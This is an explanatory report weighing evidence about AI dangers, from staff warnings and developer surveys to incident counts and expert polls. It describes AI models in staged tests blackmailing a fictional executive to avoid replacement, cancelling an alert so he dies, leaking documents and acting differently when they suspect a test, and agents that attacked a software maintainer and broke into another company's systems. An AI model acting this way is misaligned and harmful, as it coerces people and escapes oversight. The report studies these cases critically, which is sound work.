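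In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He noted that AI systems from several developers had recently broken out of test environments and into the computers of real companies.

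Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with the 10 per cent that AI Impacts found in 2022 when it asked researchers about losing control of AI. The gap is larger than it looks because the researchers' figure had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years. He is therefore considerably more worried than the median researcher was in 2022. Nobody has published an earlier estimate by Hubinger to compare this one with.

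In a blog post the same week, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer. He considered it dangerous to race to build AI that designs its own successors, and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control.

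### What a signature or a resignation can show

About a hundred times as many people signed the July 2026 statement as signed the "right to warn" letter of 2024. That ratio is not even a rough guide to how much worry grew, because the 2024 letter criticised the signatories' own employers, while the 2026 statement had their employers' approval. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

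The number of signatures can rise even if worry does not. For example, an engineer who was equally worried in 2024 and 2026 might have kept quiet in 2024 because she could have lost her shares, then signed in 2026 because the head of her company had already done so.

The signatories are also unrepresentative of the industry. Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, supplied 47 per cent of the names on the first day, while Google, which employs many times more people, supplied 17 per cent. Staff who think the danger is exaggerated had no statement of their own to sign, and people seldom resign publicly to say they aren't worried.

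The same few people also appear in several of these events. Zaremba signed in 2023 and again in 2026. Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki and Ball had all signed the July statement before they spoke out in September. Treating each event as separate evidence would count these people twice.

Fear of reprisal, by contrast, hides worry. Harris said that many of the people Gladstone interviewed expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys in which staff said they feared retaliation. Even in July 2026, with a chief executive among the signatories, 267 of the first 1,134 (24 per cent) withheld their names.

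Public warnings leave out both staff who are afraid to speak and staff who aren't worried, and nobody knows which omission distorts the picture more. Speaking out seems to have become safer, since OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' shares in 2024, and by 2026 company leaders were voicing the same fears as their staff. Part of the increase in warnings therefore probably comes from old worries that people had kept to themselves. The rest is hard to explain without some real growth in worry, because people such as Pham and Rahtz say their own views changed, and the warnings followed events that would alarm a reasonable person.

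### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

Sceptics have long suspected that AI executives talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Investors may pay more for a company that could change history than for one that sells office software. This motive was stronger in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, adds that technology companies often say one thing in public and lobby for the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

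One reply is that warning of catastrophe is a strange way to advertise a product. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech conspiracy?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it unusual that the leaders of the most capable AI companies have all said publicly that their technology might end the world. Such remarks can frighten customers and invite regulation. Nolan notes that companies that sell shares must also describe their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones.

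The companies' own publicity also does not fit well with the theory that talk of extinction sells AI. If such talk worked, Google would presumably use it in its marketing. In July 2025, an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's assessment, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, but that the company's corporate communications rarely mentioned them. Google's own leaders and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not discuss them at all.

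The objection applies least to people who had nothing to sell. Gladstone's interviewees spoke privately and anonymously. Coxon urged his former colleagues to demand different conditions, which has no obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, have also said that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and neither runs one of these companies.

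Bores's point about lobbying is harder to answer, and the companies' conduct partly supports it. Two days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a system significantly more powerful than its best public one. An executive can sincerely fear a race and still join it, because a company that stops alone may be overtaken. But an executive who doesn't fear it would behave the same way, so leaders' public remarks are weak evidence of what they feel. Testimony from staff who criticise their employers deserves more weight.

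### Developers who use AI at work

One large repeated survey covers people who use AI professionally, although few of them build it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag (2026). Our World in Data warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because people who visit the site often are more likely to see the survey.

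The table combines results from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2023 figure for trust is calculated from a report by the site's owner, Prosus (2024), that trust rose by one point from 2023 to 2024. All figures are percentages, and a dash means no comparable or readily available figure.

| Year of answers | Favourable to using AI tools | Unfavourable | Trust the accuracy of the output | Distrust it |
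|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | – | 42 | – |
| 2024 | 72 | 6 | 43 | 30 |
| 2025 | 60 | 20 | 33 | 46 |
| 2026 | 62 | 22 | – | – |

Developers' answers about AI were less favourable in 2025 than in 2024, but Stack Overflow's survey seems to have asked different groups in the two years. In 2024, 60,907 people said whether they used AI tools, and 76 per cent of them did or planned to. That is about 46,000 people, almost exactly the number who answered the question about favourability (45,873), which suggests that only users and those planning to use AI were asked it. In 2025, nearly everyone answered it, including the 16 per cent who neither used AI nor intended to. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes the change as enthusiasm cooling as the novelty wore off.

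People who have decided against a tool seldom speak well of it. If none of that 16 per cent gave a favourable answer in 2025, all the favourable answers came from the other 84 per cent, and the share within that group was:

0.597 ÷ 0.838 ≈ 0.71

That is only one point below the 72 per cent of 2024. The same applies to trust. In 2024 the question seems to have gone only to people who already used AI tools, who made up 78.5 per cent of respondents in 2025. If no one else trusted the output in 2025, the share among users was:

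0.327 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 0.42

In 2024 it was 43 per cent. Both calculations assume that nobody who avoids AI tools thinks well of them. A few surely do, so the true figures for 2025 are somewhat lower than 71 and 42. Still, most of the well-known drop in developers' trust may come from the change in who answered.

The 2026 results are misleading in the opposite direction, because Stack Overflow changed the answers developers could choose from when asked about trust. It announced that 87 per cent of developers had some trust in AI's output, up from 31 per cent a year earlier (its own report for 2025 gives 33). The 87 per cent includes 48 per cent who trust the output when they can easily check it and 16 per cent who trust it only for low-risk tasks. In 2025, a programmer this cautious might well have chosen "somewhat distrust". The questions about favourability are more alike in the two years, and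 there the favourable share rose by about two points and the unfavourable share by about one (from 20.4 to 21.5 per cent). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) mentions only the growth in positive feeling.

Even a real fall in trust would not mean that developers had become more afraid of AI. In 2025, their most common complaint, made by 66 per cent, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite". A programmer who distrusts the tool because it often makes mistakes may feel safe in her job for the same reason. If it stops making mistakes, she will trust it more and may begin to worry about her salary.

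The survey's question about jobs comes closer to measuring fear, and the answers changed much less. In 2025, 64 per cent of developers did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68 per cent in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Among people still learning to code, the share who saw a threat stayed at 15 per cent, while the share who saw none rose from 58 to 64 per cent.

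By 2026, web developers' trust in AI tools was growing, but so was their fear for their jobs. In a survey summarised in CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement*, 88 per cent said that AI tools had improved significantly over the past year, but they ranked job displacement as the top AI risk. Lenny's Newsletter (2026), which surveys technology workers every year, summed up their mood in 2025 as "burned out, but optimistic". A year later, it found that about half felt more capable and confident because of AI, while the other half were less sure that there was still a place for them.

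## Which dangers from AI have been observed, and which are still predictions?

Web developers fear losing their jobs to AI, and some people have already lost work to it. The staff who signed the July 2026 statement fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can control it, a prediction they base on arguments and trends.

Evidence about the dangers of AI falls into three classes. An observed harm is damage that an AI system, or a person using one, has already caused. Observed test behaviour is something an AI system did in an experiment or evaluation that would be harmful outside it. A predicted scenario is a harm that has not occurred but that people infer from arguments or trends. Some of these predictions are very likely to come true, although critics often call such scenarios speculative. For example, if a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot next month, the chatbot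 will almost certainly give some customers wrong information about fees.

### Evidence, timing and size

Many writers instead divide the dangers of AI into near-term and long-term ones. This is a different division, because a near-term danger can still be a prediction. The mistakes of the bank's chatbot, for example, are only weeks away, but nobody has observed them yet. Observed harms can also last a long time. If a faulty credit-scoring system refused a family a mortgage ten years ago, that family may be poorer for decades.

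How large a danger is and whether it has been observed are also separate questions. An AI error that killed 60 hospital patients would be far smaller than human extinction, but it too is a prediction until it happens. Observed frauds may each cost a victim a few hundred dollars and still add up to a very large sum.

Classifying a danger as observed or predicted does not show how likely it is. Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a major harm event from AI by 2050 was more likely than not, but it is still a prediction. Extinction also remains a prediction, no matter how many researchers think it possible.

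### Sorting the hard cases

Fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or sound made with AI) is an observed harm. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* describes a wave of scams that the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke about in March 2025. Fraudsters used fake videos of him to convince fans, mostly older women, that he was in a private relationship with them. Some sent money, and one woman nearly divorced her husband. Romance fraud is much older than AI, so AI is responsible only for the additional fraud that the fake videos made possible, which is hard to measure.

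Job losses are harder to classify because the loss and its cause need separate evidence. If a clinic cuts a bookkeeper's hours and gives her work to a chatbot, that is an observed harm. But a company that blames AI for dismissing 500 people may have planned the cuts anyway because sales were falling, and may think that AI sounds better to investors. AI's effect on jobs can also go unnoticed, since a company can use it instead of hiring people and never announce it. When Gallup asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, the answers are predictions, even if some respondents have already lost work.

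It can also be hard to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them will take their own lives for reasons unrelated to AI, so the fact that someone used one isn't enough to show that it contributed. Records of the conversations are better evidence, although even complete records can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues studied more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, an AI companion, and Stanford HAI reports that they found chatbots contributing to harm in four roles: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. A death belongs among the observed harms if the records give good reason to think the chatbot played one of these roles, and is an alleged harm until then.

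AI models have been observed blackmailing fictional people in staged tests, which harmed nobody. The claim that AI systems will blackmail real employees is a prediction based partly on this behaviour. News reports that don't mention the staging make the test behaviour look like harm to a real person.

### What incident counts measure

Stanford HAI takes its main figures for observed harm from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent in one year. The count includes near misses, so it is somewhat broader than observed harm.

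Human editors check every submission, and many cases come from journalists, so the count depends on how much harm occurs and how much of it reaches the news. If 2,000 harmful incidents happened every year, and journalists reported 12 per cent of them one year and 18 per cent the next, the count would rise from 240 to 360, about as much as the real count did, even though the amount of harm had not changed. Journalists were probably more interested in AI in 2025 than in 2022, and readers more likely to recognise an AI failure and submit it. Stanford HAI also warns that the database leans towards English-language media and widely publicised cases.

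The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second source, which automatically searches the news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and an average of 326 a month over six months. That average is equivalent to about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the figure from the AI Incident Database. Both series rise steeply, but greater press interest in AI would push both up, so together they are weaker evidence of a rise in incidents than two independent measurements would be.

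A survey by McKinsey and the AI Index asked organisations directly about AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 per cent reported at least one. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. This suggests a real increase, concentrated in organisations that already had problems. The evidence is weak, because few respondents reported incidents and a company that starts looking for incidents will find more of them.

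None of these counts measures severity, since a single entry can represent one defrauded customer or thousands. There is also no obvious way to add up different kinds of harm, such as a woman's lost savings and Grok's antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced these in July 2025 after an update loosened its filters. The counts are good evidence that AI causes many kinds of harm, and moderate evidence that harm is increasing. They can't show that harm grew by 55 per cent in 2025. They also can't show that each use of AI became more dangerous, because the number of uses grew too.

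### A blackmail test with sixteen models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, reports the best-known AI behaviour seen in tests that year. The company uses the term for cases where an AI agent (a system that can take actions as well as answer questions) chooses a harmful action to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including its own.

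Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read a fictional company's e-mails and send its own. The e-mails revealed that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with another AI system and was having an affair. Nobody instructed the models to blackmail him. In one version, the model also had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction. In another, the replacement had the same goals as Alex but worked better. A control version had no threat of replacement and no clash of goals.

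The table shows how often eight of the models did so, as a percentage of 100 runs in the first two versions.

| Model | Replacement and clash of goals | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 0 |
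| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The control version shows that access to damaging information was not enough to produce blackmail. The effect of the other conditions varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80 runs when its goal clashed with the company's and in none when it faced replacement alone, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so at a high rate in both versions. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent when it was given three safety rules, including an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage. In a separate test, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent.

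The rates don't measure how often these models would blackmail people in ordinary use, because Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make harmful behaviour by two of its own models more likely. It also left the model only two options, accepting replacement or doing something harmful. The e-mails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable and that Kyle's possible successors agreed with him. The important facts also appeared close together, which may have made the model more likely to use them. Anthropic said in its report that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

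Another difficulty is that a model may treat the situation as a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting, and ran the scenario 500 times. The model stated that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent of runs and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of those. It stated that it was in an evaluation in 64.8 per cent of runs, and the blackmail rate there was only 6.5 per cent. In the remaining 13.8 per cent it gave no verdict. Together, the first two groups contribute the following share of blackmail to the total:

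0.214 × 0.551 + 0.648 × 0.065 ≈ 0.16

The overall blackmail rate was between 16 and 30 per cent, depending on what happened in the runs without a verdict. This is far below the rates in the table, so raising the possibility of a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail.

Anthropic suggests that less artificial scenarios might produce more blackmail. That is possible, but the comparison was not a randomized experiment. Something else in a run, such as a more dramatic line of reasoning, could have led the model both to judge the scenario real and to commit blackmail. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

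### Critics and defenders of the test

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Excited researchers collected impressive anecdotes, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, see a similar danger in tests where the scenario steers a model towards the behaviour the researchers are looking for.

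They distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). In their view, the blackmail study shows that models can behave harmfully but gives little evidence of whether they tend to do so in less contrived situations. They also suspect that a menacing story makes ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also informed that another is better, may waver between the two, and this would not seem threatening. They argue that many reports of models resisting shutdown involve the same kind of conflict.

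Their complaint that such studies often lack control conditions applies less to the blackmail test, which had one. But a more extreme test in the same study supports their warning about confusion. Models could cancel an emergency alert and leave Kyle to die, and most of the ten models in the published results did so at least half the time. Anthropic had left out models that cancelled the alert in more than 1 per cent of control runs, which gave them no reason to let Kyle die, because those models had apparently misunderstood the situation.

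Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, reports that the blogger nostalgebraist was harsher, calling the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". Zvi replied that the critics were demanding a rigour they don't ask of other research. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later gave the critics some support by saying, as quoted in Willison (2026), that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", so that policymakers would have something concrete to picture. This wish to persuade is a reason to ask how the researchers chose the scenario, though it doesn't make the results false.

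Anthropic defends the test as a search for possible failures, not a measure of how common they are. Developers train their models not to blackmail anyone, so even an improbable scenario can reveal that the training failed. This is a good answer to the complaint that the scenario was unrealistic, but it does not justify treating 96 per cent as a forecast.

Salib (2025), a law professor at the University of Houston, draws a stronger conclusion in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. He accepts that the 96 per cent is not a forecast, but argues that situations with limited options arise often because companies regularly replace one model with another. Replacement is routine, but the test also required a compromising secret, an unreachable boss and a deadline, which seldom occur together. He is more convincing when he points out that the instructions were milder than in earlier studies, including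 one in which researchers told models that nothing but their goal mattered. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models were just obeying an order to succeed at any cost.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much a staged failure should raise estimates of how likely a real one is. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take seriously the risk that AI could threaten humanity. Anthropic says it saw no sign in its research that models blackmail people spontaneously.

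### How a worry changes class

A predicted danger can become an observed one. When Anthropic published its test in 2025, AI agents had pressured people by threatening their reputations only in simulations. A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cited a real case. After a programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The paper also reports other failures in new experiments, including help with fraud, but presents them as early warning signs rather than real incidents.

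A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. METR examines the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish.

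The agents were taking part in a test, but they broke into a real company, so this counts as an observed harm. The specific worry that AI agents could attack outsiders without being told to is therefore no longer only a prediction. The broader worry that AI could permanently escape human control is still a prediction. The break-in makes it more plausible by confirming one step in the argument, but other steps, such as agents surviving every attempt to stop them, remain unconfirmed.

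Many accounts of AI deception cite a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The lie may still count as behaviour observed in a test, but the test did not show GPT-4 devising and carrying out the whole plan on its own.

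Test results also go out of date as developers train new models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. That is real progress. But when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it wrote in a document quoted by Willison that it did not trust the model's results on these scenarios to reflect how the model would behave in real situations, because the model had often said it was being tested. Training can also remove one behaviour and leave related ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic says its checks still cannot rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

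### Is it wise to wait for observed harm?

Some people conclude, for good reasons, that governments should concentrate on harms that have already happened and wait for more evidence before acting on predictions. People can imagine far more disasters than any government can prepare for, and the history of ape language research shows that clever people can persuade each other of something false. Precautions can also do harm, for example by delaying a useful medicine. Observed harms show who needs help and which remedies work, as when airlines change their procedures after a crash investigation.

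This argument assumes that small harms will come before large ones and resemble them, and that people will notice the small ones and have enough time to respond. Aviation meets these conditions, because a crash kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage to study. But nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so anyone who wants to wait for evidence about that risk has to accept evidence from lesser events.

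The opposing argument is that such evidence may come too late. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators behind METR's report, calls the break-in "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and adds that it might be the last. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes a debate after METR's report was published over whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to control the pace of AI development. It also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's remark that the incident would have been dismissed as "too on the nose" if it had been a story. His remark is a fair warning against rejecting a prediction because it sounds like fiction. But people remember predictions that came true more easily than those that failed, so one striking success is weak evidence for the rest.

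People who want to act early assume that AI could go from causing manageable accidents to causing irreversible damage faster than governments can react. They also assume that they understand the danger well enough to choose precautions that would help. If they don't, an early rule could guard against the wrong problem and make people feel safe when they are not.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on warnings. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 billion dollars and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and precautions costing 1 billion would prevent it if taken in time. If there is a 95 per cent chance that a smaller incident would give enough warning, the expected loss from waiting is:

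0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5 billion dollars

Waiting is cheaper than acting now if a timely warning is likely enough. If the chance of one is only 50 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 5 billion dollars, and acting now is cheaper. The disaster is equally likely in both cases, so two people can agree on how likely it is and still disagree about whether to wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were divided on this point.

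Tests can provide evidence of danger before anyone is harmed. Regulators already require trials before a company can sell a new medicine, and Anthropic describes its own experiments as a search for early warnings. But this only works if AI systems behave in tests as they do elsewhere. If models get better at recognising tests, good results will prove less, and governments will have to learn more from real incidents.

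## Do people worry more about observed dangers or predicted ones?

When asked to name their greatest worry, AI researchers mostly choose harmful uses of AI, and few choose human extinction. The public also thinks AI is more likely to cause harms such as misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe. Yet more than a third of researchers give an extinction-level disaster at least a one-in-ten chance. Members of the public who worry about one kind of danger also tend to worry about the other.

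### The one thing that most worries researchers

The University College London (UCL) survey is the best evidence of what researchers worry about when they answer without a list to choose from. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 replies when they asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. The table shows the eight most common categories of reply and four smaller ones.

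| Category | Share of replies (%) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 | Criminals or other people using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9 | Incorrect or unsuitable use |
| Misinformation | 8.8 | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1 | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4 | Non-experts misunderstanding what AI is |
| General effects on society | 5.2 | Changes to relationships and social norms |
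| Hype | 5.1 | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5 | Unfair results for some groups |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 | Keeping AI in line with human values |
| Existential risk | 3.4 | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Nothing | 1.4 | No worry at all |
| Fraud | 0.9 | Scams and deception |

The shares for all 51 categories add up to about 137 per cent because the team could put each reply in up to three categories.

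The ranking depends partly on how the team defined the categories. One researcher sorted a tenth of the replies into 65 groups, which the team then discussed and reduced. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this work and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the result. Worries about very capable AI were split into five categories: existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and loss of human agency. Merged, these would cover at most 12 per cent of replies and rank above malicious use. But a fair comparison would also merge the categories about how people use AI. Nearly 25 per cent of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, about twice the share that mentioned very capable AI.

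The other 97 per cent of researchers do not necessarily worry most about observed harms. Karanam notes that few of the researchers who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so someone who writes "bad actors" may be thinking of telephone scams, which happen every day, or of an engineered virus, which remains a prediction. The team's example of a worry about jobs is a fear of "massive unemployment", which had not happened either. The replies do show that researchers worry more about people using AI badly than about AI escaping human control.

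As in surveys of the public, the figures were much higher when the UCL team gave respondents a list of worries. According to Tech Brew, 77 per cent ticked misinformation, 65 per cent the use of personal data without consent, and 59 per cent cybercrime. Even so, only 9 per cent in the same survey thought that AI has more risks than benefits, while 54 per cent thought it has more benefits and 33 per cent thought the two were roughly equal.

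### Company and university researchers

Researchers at companies named much the same worries as those at universities. They mentioned hype more often (7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent at universities) and jobs slightly more often (9 per cent, compared with 7). Almost none mentioned the environment, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. About 3 per cent of each group mentioned existential risk. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

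In the summer of 2024, researchers at companies were no more preoccupied with extinction than university researchers. This is compatible with the warnings that staff at the leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The warnings came two years later, and UCL surveyed researchers from any company whose employees post papers online, including many companies that only apply AI.

Respondents' greatest worry varied more with their expectations about the future of AI than with their type of employer. The team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable without defining the term, which usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as humans. Fifty-one per cent agreed and 24 per cent disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry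 for 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices have made the debate about AI more extreme than the opinions of the people who study it. In their view, most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it. They recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

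The survey supports the first part of this conclusion better than the recommendation. It shows convincingly that extinction is not most researchers' greatest worry, but a danger can deserve a government's attention even if it is few people's greatest worry. Few doctors would name a new pandemic as their greatest worry about their work, but most would still want the government to prepare for one. The recommendation also assumes that work on predicted dangers takes effort away from present ones, which the survey did not test.

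### How 3 per cent and 38 per cent can both be right

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of very powerful AI. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, between 41 and 51 per cent gave it at least that chance, depending on the version of the question. A newspaper could report from these figures that up to half of AI researchers fear extinction, or from the UCL figure that hardly any do.

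The UCL survey asked each person for one greatest worry, while AI Impacts asked how likely extinction was. A researcher could be certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election and also think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, probably after his own lifetime. Without changing his mind, he would write "misinformation" in the UCL survey, and AI Impacts would count him among those who give extinction at least a 10 per cent chance.

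AI Impacts' results confirm that such views are common. The table lists the five scenarios, out of eleven, that researchers most often said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern (%) |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86 |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79 |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73 |
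| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people | 73 |
| Worse economic inequality | 71 |

False information was again the top concern in the AI Impacts survey, which critics say focuses too much on extinction. The same sample of researchers gave the high probabilities of disaster, so the difference between the UCL and AI Impacts figures comes mainly from the questions, although UCL's sample was also broader.

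AI Impacts similarly found that most researchers considered the problem Stuart Russell described at least very important, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

One might object that anyone who sincerely believed in a 10 per cent chance of extinction would worry about that more than about fake videos. A 10 per cent chance of eight billion deaths means 800 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. If worry followed this arithmetic, the researchers who give such estimates should all have named extinction, and the fact that they didn't would suggest that they don't hold those estimates seriously.

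The objection has some force, since someone who types "10" may mean little more than "unlikely but possible". But people don't worry about other dangers in proportion to their probability either. A man of fifty may know that he has a considerable chance of dying of heart disease and still lie awake over next month's rent. Worry also depends on how soon a danger will arrive, how easily a person can picture it and whether they can do anything about it. Doubts about the future of AI don't fully explain the UCL result, since even among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, only about one in twenty named existential risk or alignment.

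Few researchers worry most about extinction, but a large minority consider it a real possibility, and these two findings are compatible.

### A panel of risk specialists in late 2025

The Delphi study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland is more recent than these two surveys but questioned a different kind of expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 people who work on the risks of AI assessed 24 dangers, from biased decisions to AI pursuing goals of its own. Nearly all had at least two years' experience in the field. Only 4 per cent of those who named their employer worked for a company that builds the most advanced AI.

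The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November; 214 completed all three rounds. For each danger they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected its effects to be by 2030. An expert who gave 50 points to "substantial", 40 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic" was estimating a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

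They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take affordable precautions. The table shows the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe for the five dangers with the highest expected severity if nothing changes.

| Danger | No new precautions (%) | Affordable precautions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
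| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 | 11 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 | 7 |
| False information | 12.8 | 5 to 10 |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 dangers had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

The researchers also asked each expert to choose the three dangers that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power (23.5), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6) and AI with dangerous capabilities (21.6). As in the UCL survey, no single worry dominated. Even the most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5 per cent that each danger would have received if the experts had picked at random.

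The list mixes observed and predicted dangers, often within one item. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, while mass deaths from an AI-designed weapon remain a prediction. One expert chose biased decisions, fraud and the loss of a shared reality because these were "already materialising and set to worsen". Many people probably think about AI in the same way, predicting larger harms because of those they have seen and worrying about both.

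### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The 18 dangers sound less alarming once the definition of a catastrophe is clear. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's web page, gives the result in its opening summary but defines a catastrophe only further down, so a reader who stops at the summary could easily imagine millions of deaths. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and reaching the top level in any one of them could count as a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of $100 billion, several countries losing electricity, a worldwide collapse of democracy or a "global loss of privacy".

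These thresholds are not equally high. If a loss of 100 billion dollars is as bad as a million deaths, each death counts for only 100,000 dollars:

100,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100,000 dollars

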